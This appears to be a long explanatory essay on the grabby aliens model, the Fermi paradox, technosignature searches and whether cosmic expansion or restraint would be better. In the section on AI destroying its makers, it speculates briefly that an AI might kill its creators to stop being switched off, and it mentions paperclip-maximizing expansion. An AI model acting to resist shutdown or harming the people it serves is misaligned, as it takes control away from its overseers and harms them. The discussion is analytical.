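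Kipping's full calculation includes the expansion of space and assumes launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If one galaxy in a million had launched a wave at 10% of light speed, these waves would have taken half the universe by now. Near light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. It would take only ten times as many launches to raise the share from half to 99.9%.

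This limits how common unrestrained behavior can be, without assuming anything about how life evolves. If the average galaxy had produced even one technological civilization by now, no more than about one in a million of those civilizations could have launched such waves, or the waves would already have taken over half of the universe. The calculation gives only an upper limit, and it is equally consistent with no civilization ever having launched one.

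### Would a typical observer find itself here?

Inferring a deadline from our date requires a rule for reasoning from our own place in the universe. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the actual observers in some chosen group, called a reference class. The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to hypotheses on which more such observers exist. Hanson and colleagues use a form of self-sampling when they treat our date as a random draw from the dates of other civilizations.

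Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in 2022 and got opposite answers from the two assumptions. He was almost certain under self-indication that there would be many grabby civilizations in the part of the universe we can still affect, but about 85% confident under self-sampling that there would be none. Self-sampling favored few hard steps and short-lived habitable planets, because these make our date typical without any deadline.

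In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson replied that Cook's starting assumptions already favored this result. Cook's three versions had medians of zero, one and three hard steps. Their median limit on how long a planet stays habitable was about ten billion years, but Hanson puts the median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion. Cook had also tried a median limit of 500 billion years, and the evidence still lowered it to seven billion. Hanson objected that 60% of the probability in that version was on universes with less than one grabby civilization per observable volume, too few to set a deadline. Cook answered that short-lived planets fit our date better even where there is a deadline. They agree that few hard steps or short-lived planets could explain our date without any aliens, so evidence from biology and astronomy could resolve more of the disagreement than another choice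 of starting assumptions.

Self-indication favors a high $R$, because quiet civilizations add observers like us without taking the space where others could arise. Someone who accepts it should expect grabby civilizations to exist but lower their estimate of the chance that any particular civilization, including ours, becomes one.

Kipping applies self-indication to his own model. If observers appear in proportion to the launch rate $\lambda$, and only in the space that no wave has taken, their number is proportional to

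$$\lambda e^{-k\lambda}$$

where $k$ depends on the speed and timing of the waves. This is highest when $k\lambda=1$, and about 63% of the universe is then taken. Kipping also argues that self-indication would otherwise lead us to expect a crowded universe, so the silence suggests that something is suppressing observers. He acknowledges that expanding probes are not the only thing that could do this. Self-sampling gives much less guidance. Even if probes have taken 99.9% of the universe, any observers who arise naturally will do so in the rest, so our existence there does little to favor one share over another.

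### The Doomsday objection

Critics of the grabby aliens model point out that its inference has the same form as the Doomsday argument. According to that argument, we would be surprisingly early among all humans if trillions more were still to be born, so humanity will probably end soon. Many people think the Doomsday argument must be flawed.

Suppose a million civilizations will arise on their own planets if nobody expands, but only 1,000 will if expansion sets a deadline. If ours is equally likely to be any of them, it is certain to be among the first 1,000 if there is a deadline, but has only a one-in-1,000 chance if there isn't. Our early date therefore multiplies the odds of a deadline by 1,000. But if those odds started at one in a million, they rise to only one in 1,000.

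The critics doubt that anyone can say what the initial odds should be. The odds have to reflect what we know about physics and the history of the universe but not our own place in it, and nobody has ever been in the position of knowing only the former. They also say that different background evidence would reverse the argument. If we might have been members of a grabby civilization, finding ourselves on our home planet before any expansion would be evidence against the model, because nearly all observers in a universe full of grabby civilizations would live later and inside one.

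Hanson and colleagues avoid the reversal by comparing us only with civilizations that arise outside everyone else's territory. This restriction is reasonable if the question is when such civilizations begin. But our early date supports the model only if we restrict the comparison this way, and we can't determine from astronomical observations whether we should.

The critics also consider the model unlikely from the start, because it assumes that births follow a power law and that the civilizations expand fast, endure, make visible changes and prevent others from arising. If each of these five assumptions independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%.

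Hanson and colleagues note, however, that the deadline would still explain our early date if grabby civilizations change their surroundings too subtly for us to have noticed. In that case, we could not infer from the empty sky how fast they expand. Ivliev similarly argues that the model mainly limits the number of expanding civilizations rather than their visibility. The deadline does require them to prevent new civilizations from arising, so expansionists that let others develop would not explain our early date.

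### Steps that may not have been hard

Other critics question the power law. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that none of the steps to humanity was hard. They think humans took so long to appear because Earth's environment had to change first, for example by accumulating oxygen, and that each new form of life arose fairly quickly once conditions allowed.

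The usual candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which makes it look improbable. Mills and colleagues reply that the first success may have prevented later ones by taking all the available space or changing the environment. Other successes may also have died out without leaving a trace. For example, one kind of amoeba acquired the structures it uses for photosynthesis directly from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, although biologists long thought that complex cells had done this only once, more than a billion years ago. Only three species of this amoeba are known, and if they had lived and died out in the distant past, we would probably never have found out that it happened a second time.

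If Mills and colleagues are right, civilizations might appear a few billion years after their planets form, whether their stars last ten billion years or ten trillion. Our early date would be much less surprising, and there would be less need for a deadline to explain it. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each step might have been delayed until conditions were right. But he thinks it would then be a remarkable coincidence for the steps to be so evenly spaced, and for the usual gap to match the time Earth has left. The gaps between the five candidates range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years.

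This evidence is weaker than it looks. The hard-steps model predicts equal gaps between steps only on average across many histories. If five steps fall at random within a fixed period, the longest of the six gaps is typically more than ten times the shortest. The gaps in Earth's history are more even than that, perhaps partly because people chose the list of steps after looking at the dates.

Hanson also objects that something must still explain why the universe looks empty. If no step up to humanity was hard, civilizations like ours should be common. An enormous obstacle would then have to lie between our stage and visible expansion, or such expansion might be impossible. In the model's terms, $R$ would be extremely high.

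### Red dwarfs

The long-lived stars that make humanity look early are mostly red dwarfs, which are small and dim. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) combines our early date with a second puzzle, that we orbit a yellow star even though red dwarfs are more common and many have Earth-sized planets at suitable distances. It concludes from a statistical analysis that red dwarfs are unlikely to host observers like us. If so, most of the future that makes us look early would lack such observers even without grabby aliens.

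Hanson and colleagues had considered this kind of explanation in 2021. Planets close to a red dwarf may be exposed to flares or always keep the same side toward their star. But these problems would rule out advanced life only if it had to develop much as it did on Earth, and they matter less in oceans, which seem to cover many planets. Removing the puzzle would require ruling out nearly all small stars, not just showing that they are less suitable.

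A deadline doesn't explain the color of our star very well, though. If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable as Earth, most civilizations that arose before the deadline would probably orbit red dwarfs, because red dwarfs are so much more common. If civilizations couldn't arise around red dwarfs, that would help explain both the color of our star and our early date.

How strongly our star counts against red dwarfs also depends on whether we count civilizations, inhabited planets or individual observers. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) argues for counting individual observers. Suppose that red dwarfs have ten times as many civilizations as yellow stars, but each has only a hundredth as many individuals. A random civilization would then probably orbit a red dwarf, but a random individual would have a 91% chance of orbiting a yellow star. It would be unsurprising that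 we orbit a yellow star, even though red dwarfs had most of the civilizations, including most of those that might expand.

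## Could restraint explain why no expanding civilization is seen?

In the grabby aliens model, the sky looks empty because expanding civilizations are far away and would arrive soon after their light. Another possibility is that civilizations able to expand choose not to.

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the enormous number of places where civilizations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. Michael Hart sharpened the problem in 1975 by imagining a civilization that sends expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, and whose colonies later do the same. If the ships travel at a tenth of light speed and hardly pause between trips, they will cross most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years. Hart's upper estimate was two million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem*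 (2026). The Galaxy's disk is about ten billion years old, so Hart took the absence of visitors as evidence that nobody else is out there. Tipler reached the same conclusion using self-copying probes instead of colonists.

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, break the argument that no other civilizations exist into steps. If others exist, they are probably here, and if they are here, we have probably observed them. We haven't, so they don't exist. The second step is doubtful, because a probe one to ten meters across could sit in the asteroid belt unnoticed. Explanations based on restraint instead deny the first step, that others would have come here.

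### What searches have ruled out

Astronomers can look for expansion far from the Solar System. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilization that collects a star's light must eventually release the energy as heat, which would make the star unusually bright in the infrared. Astronomers call a swarm of light collectors around a star a Dyson sphere. If a civilization built Dyson spheres throughout its galaxy, the whole galaxy would glow in the infrared.

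The G-HAT survey looked for this glow in 100,000 galaxies observed by WISE, an infrared space telescope. According to *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), none was turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat, and only 50 could have been turning more than half. Dust in regions of intense star formation presumably explains those 50. If a survey would have noticed every case but finds none among $n$ galaxies, the true share is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. On that assumption, at most about three galaxies in 100,000 turn more than 85% of their starlight into waste heat.

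Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, studied far fewer galaxies in much more detail. They modeled the stars, dust and central black hole of 129 galaxies from their brightness in 24 bands between ultraviolet and infrared. When they added artificial swarms to the data, their method could detect one that absorbed only 4–5% of the starlight in a galaxy with little star formation. They found no real swarms, which implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms absorbing a quarter of their starlight.

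*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) gives limits on waste heat of 1.7–2.9% of starlight for about 20,000 galaxies. But Curtis and colleagues point out that these percentages come from dividing a typical heat limit by the brightness of the Milky Way, so they don't measure any individual galaxy. The study excluded galaxies whose infrared colors suggested an active black hole or a burst of star formation, and a galaxy full of Dyson spheres might have similar colors.

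A civilization could also hold most of a galaxy's stars without using much of its light. Curtis and colleagues note that a galaxy's brightest stars produce most of its light, but its small stars are far more numerous and last much longer. A civilization that wanted a dependable energy supply might prefer the small ones.

Within the Milky Way, astronomers can search individual stars. Suazo and Zackrisson (2022), in *Project Hephaistos I*, examined about 270,000 stars within 330 light-years. They found that at most about one in 50,000 could have a Dyson sphere near room temperature that captured 90% of the star's light. The project then searched five million stars for less complete spheres and in 2024 announced seven candidates, all red dwarfs. Each candidate's extra infrared light was between 7% and 17% of the star's light.

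Follow-up observations have explained most of these candidates. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the seven stars and three later additions otherwise look like ordinary red dwarfs, with no clear sign that they are young, which often explains dust around a star. Radio observations had already traced the infrared light of candidate G to an active galaxy behind it. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found strong evidence of background sources for B and C and suggestive evidence for A, but no obvious sign of one for D, E or F. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report that later James Webb Space Telescope images of D and E show a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, too close for WISE to separate the two.

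That leaves F as the only one of the original seven without evidence of a background source. It passed the same archival checks as D and E, so it may well have a galaxy behind it too. Zackrisson and colleagues explain that the project underestimated this risk because it applied the chance of an accidental alignment only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long infrared wavelengths, which predicts about two cases. But a background galaxy can be the reason WISE detected a star at those wavelengths. The chance should therefore be applied to all five million stars, which gives about 60 cases, although other checks would have removed many of them.

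### Growth that cannot last

Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that civilizations don't fill the Galaxy because exponential growth is unsustainable. Civilizations that grow too fast exhaust their resources and collapse, and those that avoid collapse grow slowly. They point out that some human societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have not expanded exponentially, though their members are as intelligent as anyone else. If so, the fact that we see no other civilizations would be evidence against fast-growing civilizations, but not against all civilizations.

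Even space travel can't sustain exponential growth for long. Suppose a civilization uses the output of one star, and its needs grow by 1% a year. After 1,000 years it needs about 21,000 stars, but ships traveling at a tenth of light speed have reached only around 10,000. After 2,000 years it needs 440 million, and its ships have reached about 80,000.

But Hart's argument requires only that the frontier keep moving, not that growth be exponential. A civilization can spread to new stars while keeping its population and energy use per star constant. For the Galaxy to remain uncrossed after ten billion years, the frontier would have to move about 15,000 times more slowly than Hart assumed. Collapse explains such a delay better than slow growth does, but colonies thousands of light-years apart would all have to collapse, and survivors could start again.

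Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, describe how a collapse might happen. In cities, wages, patents, crime and total energy use all grow faster than population. A model of this growth has the form

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=aN^{\beta}-bN$$

where $N$ is the population, $a$ reflects the resources available for growth and $b$ the resources needed to maintain each person. If $\beta$ is above 1, and it is about 1.2 for some measures of modern cities, a population that is already growing becomes infinite in a finite time. A real city would run out of resources first unless some innovation reset its growth. The time between resets shrinks in proportion to $1/N^{\beta-1}$, so with a $\beta$ of 1.2, a population 1,000 times larger has only a quarter as long to find the next innovation.

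Wong and Bartlett conjecture that a civilization whose planet is connected by computers behaves like a single city. Eventually it needs innovations faster than it can produce them and collapses, which they call burnout. If it foresees this, it may deliberately give up growth for stability, and then it no longer wants to expand into space. The weak point is the step from cities to planets, which they support with an analogy but no measurements. A civilization devoted to stability might still want backups around other stars. If a civilization does burn out, they expect that its survivors or another species might build a new one, which could then expand.

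### Would machines want to expand?

The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that machines may replace biological intelligence. Natural selection favored organisms that survived and spread, but machines that design their successors may not be subject to it, so their evolution "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all." This shows only that machines could be restrained. The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on natural selection, and competition could still select among machines if their goals differed.

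*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) concludes from simulations that AI probably already dominates most of the universe. It suggests these machines ignore us because we are neither a threat nor a resource. That might explain why nobody has contacted us, but an AI that ignored people could still use the Sun's light and the asteroids.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov goes further than Rees and Livio. As Ivliev summarizes his 2026 article, civilizations will become too complex for their members to manage and will leave major decisions to AI. A rational AI would see little point in galactic expansion if the motive was prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about those motives but replies that what is rational depends on an agent's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge would have reason to send copies elsewhere whenever

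$$pV>c$$

where $p$ is the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy everything at home, $V$ the value of what the copies would save, and $c$ the resources they require. Small probes would make $c$ tiny. However, the formula leaves out any danger from the probes themselves, which could still be reason enough to stay at home.

### Waiting for a colder universe

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* proposes that advanced civilizations are aestivating, which means sleeping through a season that is too warm. Erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ requires at least

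$$E=kT\ln 2$$

of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, but in about 1.4 trillion years it will be so cold that the same energy can erase $10^{30}$ times as many bits. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore gather resources now and use them later.

The civilizations in this hypothesis have already expanded. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* acknowledges that the paradox would remain if aestivators stayed at home, because others could still have expanded. The hypothesis also requires that aestivators can hold their territory against rivals and are almost invisible while they wait. It predicts that they would slow natural processes that waste resources they want to use later, but the stars around us seem to be burning their fuel undisturbed.

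Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to wait for the universe to cool. Erasing a bit moves disorder somewhere else, and the original calculation assumes it must go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of matter that is not yet as disordered as it could be. If one object is hotter than another, an engine running on the difference can erase bits and put the disorder into the cooler object. The number of bits it can erase before the temperatures become equal does not depend on how cold space is.

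Waiting would benefit a civilization only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up such differences. Until then, even a box of inert material is useful, because it can trap some of today's background radiation and later serve as a separate store of heat. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has an additional reason to take as much of the universe as possible because the universe is cooling. If they are right, the physics behind aestivation favors expansion.

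### One exception is enough

All the explanations based on restraint face the same objection. If many civilizations could have reached us, a single expansionist among them would be enough to break the silence. Suppose there were 1,000 such civilizations and each independently had a 99% chance of staying restrained. The chance that none expanded is

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$$

or about one in 23,000. The table shows how the result depends on the number of civilizations.

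| Civilizations that could have reached us | Chance that none expands if each is restrained with probability 0.99 | Restraint needed for an even chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.93% |
| 1,000,000 | about $10^{-4365}$ | 99.99993% |

If civilizations can travel between galaxies, the requirement is stricter, because civilizations in millions of other galaxies could also reach us. Restraint also has to last. A civilization with a one-in-a-million chance each year of abandoning restraint would have a 63% chance of doing so within a million years.

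But the table also shows that restraint could be part of the explanation without being nearly universal, since moderate restraint could be enough if civilizations are rare. The chance of silence depends on the expected number of expansionists, which is the number of civilizations multiplied by the share that expand. If 99% are restrained, there can be 100 times as many civilizations for the same chance of silence as if all of them expanded.

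### Causes that civilizations share

The calculation assumes that civilizations decide independently, but a common cause might restrain them all. If there is a 10% chance of this, the chance that none of 1,000 civilizations expands rises from 0.004% to about 10%. A modest chance of a common restraint therefore explains why we see no expansion much better than a high chance that each civilization is restrained independently.

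It is harder to say what would keep every civilization at home. If long-distance travel is physically impossible, civilizations stay at home whatever they want, so we can't infer their dispositions from the silence. Popov's argument would provide a common cause if every advanced AI reached the same conclusion by reasoning. But agents can reason equally well and still want different things, and Ivliev suspects that AI might even increase those differences.

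Another possible explanation is that an early civilization prevents the rest from expanding. Under the zoo hypothesis, for example, someone has set the Earth aside as a nature reserve. To enforce such limits throughout the Galaxy, however, that civilization would have had to spread across it, so it would be restrained only in its use of resources.

### Partial and quiet settlement

Expansion might also leave gaps. In a model by Geoffrey Landis, ships have a limited range, and some colonies never start colonies of their own. If too few colonies start new ones, the expansion dies out. If slightly more do, it continues but leaves empty regions surrounded by colonies that have stopped expanding, and we might live in one of these regions. Haqq-Misra and Baum compare them to the parts of the Amazon basin that global civilization has barely touched.

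A gap would have to last, though. If ten neighboring colonies each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of sending a ship into it, it would have about a one-in-22,000 chance of staying empty for a billion years. Probes that could fly directly to distant stars would not need the colonies in between. And a gap around the Sun would not explain why other galaxies don't glow with waste heat, unless their inhabitants used little energy or had settled only small parts of them.

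Ivliev thinks expansion would be quiet. Once machines can build, repair and launch equipment in space without constant help from living beings, a civilization can send out small probes that spend most of their time dormant. The probes might carry archives, or genetic material for restoring life, and use only a little of the matter in each system they visited. Searches for waste heat would not detect them.

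This doesn't fully explain the silence, as Ivliev acknowledges. He argues that quiet probes are so useful and require so few resources that some old civilization would have sent them here if any had reached this stage within range. He says the simplest conclusion is that none did. His argument depends on whether we can tell that no probes are here, but he also calls searches for artifacts in the Solar System underdeveloped. A careful search of the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits could test the idea better than another survey of galaxies.

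### AI that destroys its makers

The "Great Filter" is Robin Hanson's term for whatever prevents nearly all lifeless matter from giving rise to a lasting, expanding civilization. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes the astronomer Michael Garrett's proposal that advanced AI might be this filter. In his proposal, civilizations develop advanced AI before they have settled other planets and are destroyed by it.

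If AI destroys most civilizations, that would explain why we see no biological ones, but an AI that outlives its makers could expand in their place. Suppose AI destroys 900 out of 1,000 civilizations, and 1% of the AI systems responsible go on to expand. That gives nine expansions on average and only about a one-in-8,500 chance of none, even if the 100 surviving civilizations never expand. For AI to explain why we see no expansion, nearly all these systems must also break down, destroy themselves or be restrained.

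*We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion* calls it unlikely that an AI would be aggressive enough to kill its makers and then not expand at all. That depends on why it killed them. If it wanted their resources, it would probably want those of other stars too. If it only wanted to stop them from switching it off, it might have little reason to expand once they were dead. An AI with no goals of its own might also have helped its makers build the weapon that destroyed them both. Such cases are possible, but they would have to be the norm to explain why we see no expanding civilization.

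### Perhaps nobody is there

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that an empty sky shouldn't surprise us. People often estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy with the Drake equation:

$$N=R_*\,f_p\,n_e\,f_l\,f_i\,f_c\,L$$

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying the rate at which stars form, the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets in each system, the fractions of those that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years such civilizations last. Using a single best guess for each factor hides how uncertain the result is.

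Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Each factor averages 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about $4\times10^{-44}$. But drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

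They then estimated the real uncertainties. The largest by far is how often life begins, for which their distribution has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The table shows the resulting probability that we are alone, before and after accounting for different observations.

| Observation | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| none | 52% | 38% |
| no civilization found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
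| no civilization within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| no glowing galaxies in the G-HAT survey | 66% | 54% |
| no settlers have reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row assumes that other civilizations would have settled the Galaxy, so it leaves out the possibility that all of them are restrained. If there is a 10% chance that some common cause stops all of them from expanding, the 99.6% falls to roughly 91%. Being alone is still a much more likely explanation unless one is already quite confident that there is a common cause.

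The result depends heavily on how little we know about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues find that it holds as long as most of the uncertainty is about steps humanity has already passed, but that it could change if the uncertainty about those steps spanned less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life that began independently on another planet would make it much less likely that life is extremely rare, and would strengthen the case that a later obstacle, such as restraint, explains why we see no expanding civilization.

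In their calculation, the silence reduces the median estimate of how often life arises by a factor of at least seven, and in one version by $10^{37}$, but it reduces the median estimate of how long civilizations last by no more than about half. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out or that interstellar travel is impossible. However, they assume that at least 1% of intelligent species become detectable, which rules out nearly universal restraint from the start. They say the conclusion could change if this fraction were radically uncertain.

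## What would expansion or restraint do to the value of the future?

If humanity is alone in the observable universe, as Sandberg and colleagues think likely, most galaxies will stay empty unless our descendants or their machines settle them. Whether that would be a loss depends on what the settlers would have done there, since one expansionist agent might fill every galaxy with happy people and another, equally expansionist, might turn every galaxy into paperclips.

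### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, which has about $10^{13}$ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform $10^{42}$ operations per second, and $10^{17}$ per second might be enough to simulate a human mind. The supercluster could then support

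$$\frac{10^{13}\times10^{42}}{10^{17}}=10^{38}$$

minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses $10^{38}$ lives, or roughly $10^{29}$ per second. Even with no simulated minds and only ten billion biological people per star, the loss is more than $10^{13}$ lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that settling galaxies safely matters far more than settling them soon. If galaxies remain usable for a billion years, delaying settlement by ten million years loses 1% of their value, as much as a one-percentage-point higher chance of never settling them. Permanent restraint would therefore be much worse than delay. By the biological count, a humanity that lived happily around one star forever would have a ten-trillionth of the people it could have had, which on this argument is almost as great a loss as extinction.

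Bostrom assumes that the extra lives would be worth living, that one person's welfare counts the same however many other people exist, and that later lives count as much as earlier ones. He adds that the conclusion holds even if these assumptions are true of only a significant part of value. But someone who thinks we have no reason to create new people, however happy, need not see empty galaxies as a waste. They might still favor settlement if some people alive now could live long enough to benefit, and would then care about speed as well as safety.

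### Value with and without a ceiling

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), part of the essay series *Better Futures*, calls a moral view linear if it holds that twice the resources, put to their best use, could achieve twice the value. It estimates that our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Someone with this view would also prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction to a guaranteed future with 100 billion happy people in the solar system. An agent that values every paperclip equally chooses PROBES for the same reason.

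People who find this fanatical may prefer a view on which value has a ceiling. Restraint then loses little if the ceiling applies to the value humanity adds. But if it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilizations, humanity's share is so small that each galaxy humanity uses adds about as much value as the one before, which makes the view linear in practice.

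A ceiling can also make expansion harmful. Suppose that $g$ star systems full of good lives and $b$ full of misery have a total value of

$$(1-2^{-g})-(1-2^{-b})$$

One good system is worth 0.5 and ten are worth 0.999. Filling all $10^{22}$ stars within reach could add only 0.001 more, and if a single one went wrong, the total would fall to 0.5. If one in a billion went wrong, the good and the bad would cancel out. The formula is only an illustration, but Forethought uses the same reasoning to argue that one bad part in $10^{22}$ could prevent a mostly great future. If there is no limit to how much misery can lower the total, a large civilization could easily be worse than nothing.

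Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling would avoid this, but it has an implication that Forethought also finds strange. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, adding a utopia around one more star would make the future mostly great.

On some environmentalist views, the best outcome might be to keep most of the cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. Some people who prioritize preventing suffering would also leave it empty. Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* predicts that space colonization would produce astronomically more suffering than life on a few planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) are more hopeful in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They think future agents will probably value things we find good or neutral, and hardly ever exactly what we find bad, so powerful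 agents pursuing their own preferences should do more good than harm on average.

This dispute is partly about how much suffering expansion would cause, since suffering could be a by-product of other goals, and partly about how much suffering matters. If every settled star had 1,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, anyone who gave a unit of suffering less than 1,000 times the weight of a unit of happiness would favor settling more stars, and anyone who gave it more than that would be opposed. On a linear view, where total value is proportional to the number of stars settled, the number affects how good or bad the outcome is but not whether it is good or bad.

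### Sharing the universe

An agent content with one galaxy can share the universe with an agent that wants as many as possible. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one group turns the Milky Way into an ordinary kind of utopia and another takes all the other galaxies. The first group gets nearly everything it wants, and the second gives up one galaxy in 20 billion. If they fought instead, with an even chance of taking everything, each would expect only about half as much. Even a much stronger expansionist should accept the deal, as long as war carries more than a one-in-20-billion chance of losing everything.

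Two agents with linear goals have less to gain from a deal. Half the resources are worth as much to each as a 50% chance of all of them, so a deal saves only what a war would destroy. They might gain more if one use of a galaxy could serve both goals, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. But this is unlikely if each goal requires a very particular use of matter. Forethought notes that people who care about worshipping different gods may find less to trade with each other than with an environmentalist.

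Wealth could make linear goals more common. As people become millions of times richer, they will satisfy their limited wants and spend most of the rest on wants that have no limit. These unlimited wants need not be altruistic. Someone might want to collect galaxies or have more shrines than a rival. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, only around 6% of what their $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5% return.

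Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, such people will make up about 1% of those with linear preferences of any kind. If the best use of resources is altruistic and linear, it might start with a share of about that size, and trade would not add much. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised that to between 5% and 10%. Forethought recommends giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, because this could satisfy those views almost fully while taking very little from the rest.

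### Conflict and threats

The bargain fails if both agents want the same galaxy and neither will accept another. An expansionist that values all galaxies equally could give up the Milky Way, but not if it regards the Milky Way as sacred. The bargain also fails if the restrained agent wants little for itself but wants every other galaxy left untouched. A restrained agent that doesn't trust its neighbor may also demand more galaxies for defense. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help with trust but not with incompatible goals.

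When threats are possible, bargaining can turn out worse than having nobody to bargain with. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over his resources. If he gives in, she uses them for things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat.

If misery weighs much more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to create, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. Forethought therefore thinks that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that means giving up other benefits. If they succeed, the linear views would be the only ones on which a mostly great future is still hard to reach through trade.

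### Would concern about suffering slow expansion?

The agents that bargain over the universe may not be a fair sample of those that could have existed. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* (Buhler 2023) argues that simple reasoning can already narrow down what expanding aliens would value. One such argument applies the grabby values selection thesis to suffering. In it, two groups want to fill space with happy minds, but only one also objects to suffering. Before launching, the group that objects has to consider whether its probes might run simulations that suffer, start wars, or end up with the wrong goals. The other group can launch at once, so it will tend to get more of the universe.

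A group concerned about suffering can't expand first and leave all its precautions for later, because once a probe has caused suffering or met a hostile neighbor, it is too late to prevent it. People who worry about suffering also tend to doubt that settling space is a good idea, so selection for expansion could remove both attitudes together.

How much a delay matters depends on where the competitors start. If both groups start on the same planet and the careful one spends a million years thinking before it expands, every galaxy it reaches will already be taken. If they start a billion light-years apart and expand at nearly the speed of light, the same delay moves their eventual border by half a million light-years, ignoring the expansion of space, which is a thousandth of the distance the careful group would otherwise have covered. Selection against concern for suffering could therefore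 be strong within a civilization but weak between civilizations, unless the concern makes some civilizations stay at home.

Some critics expect the opposite trend, arguing that a society needs openness and tolerance to keep making the discoveries that expansion requires, and that such a society would also correct its moral errors. The record on Earth is mixed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that factory farms did not exist in 1900 but now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. If agents indifferent to suffering did win, extortion by threatening to cause suffering would be less of a danger, because it would not work on them. They might still cause a great deal of suffering as a by-product.

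### If others would take the space anyway

Bostrom's calculation treats unsettled space as wasted. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) asks instead whether other civilizations would take what we left, and whether they would use it as well as we would. Let $s$ be the share of our potential resources that others would take in our absence, and let $v_h$ and $v_o$ be the value that humans and others would create with each unit. On a linear view, human restraint loses

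$$v_h-s\,v_o$$

per unit. The table shows this loss when $v_h$ is 1 and $s$ is 84%.

| Value of the others' use | Loss from human restraint |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.68 (a gain) |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.84 |

The 84% is the best guess in *Other civilizations would claim 84 of our cosmic resources* (2025), which also gives a conservative estimate of 64%. In the conservative case, humanity would get about 5% of the space within its reach if it expanded. If it didn't, other civilizations would take 64% of that share and the other 36% would stay empty, leaving an extra 1.8% of the reachable universe unused. The other civilizations would also arrive later than humanity would, after the stars had burned more of their fuel.

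Both estimates depend on a disputed step in decision theory. The universe may be so large that it contains exact copies of us, who will make the same decisions we do. If we should choose as though choosing for all of them, our decision matters more in universes with many civilizations, because those contain more copies. Both estimates therefore give those universes extra weight. Someone who counts only what a decision causes would not add this weight, and should expect most of the space we left unclaimed to stay empty.

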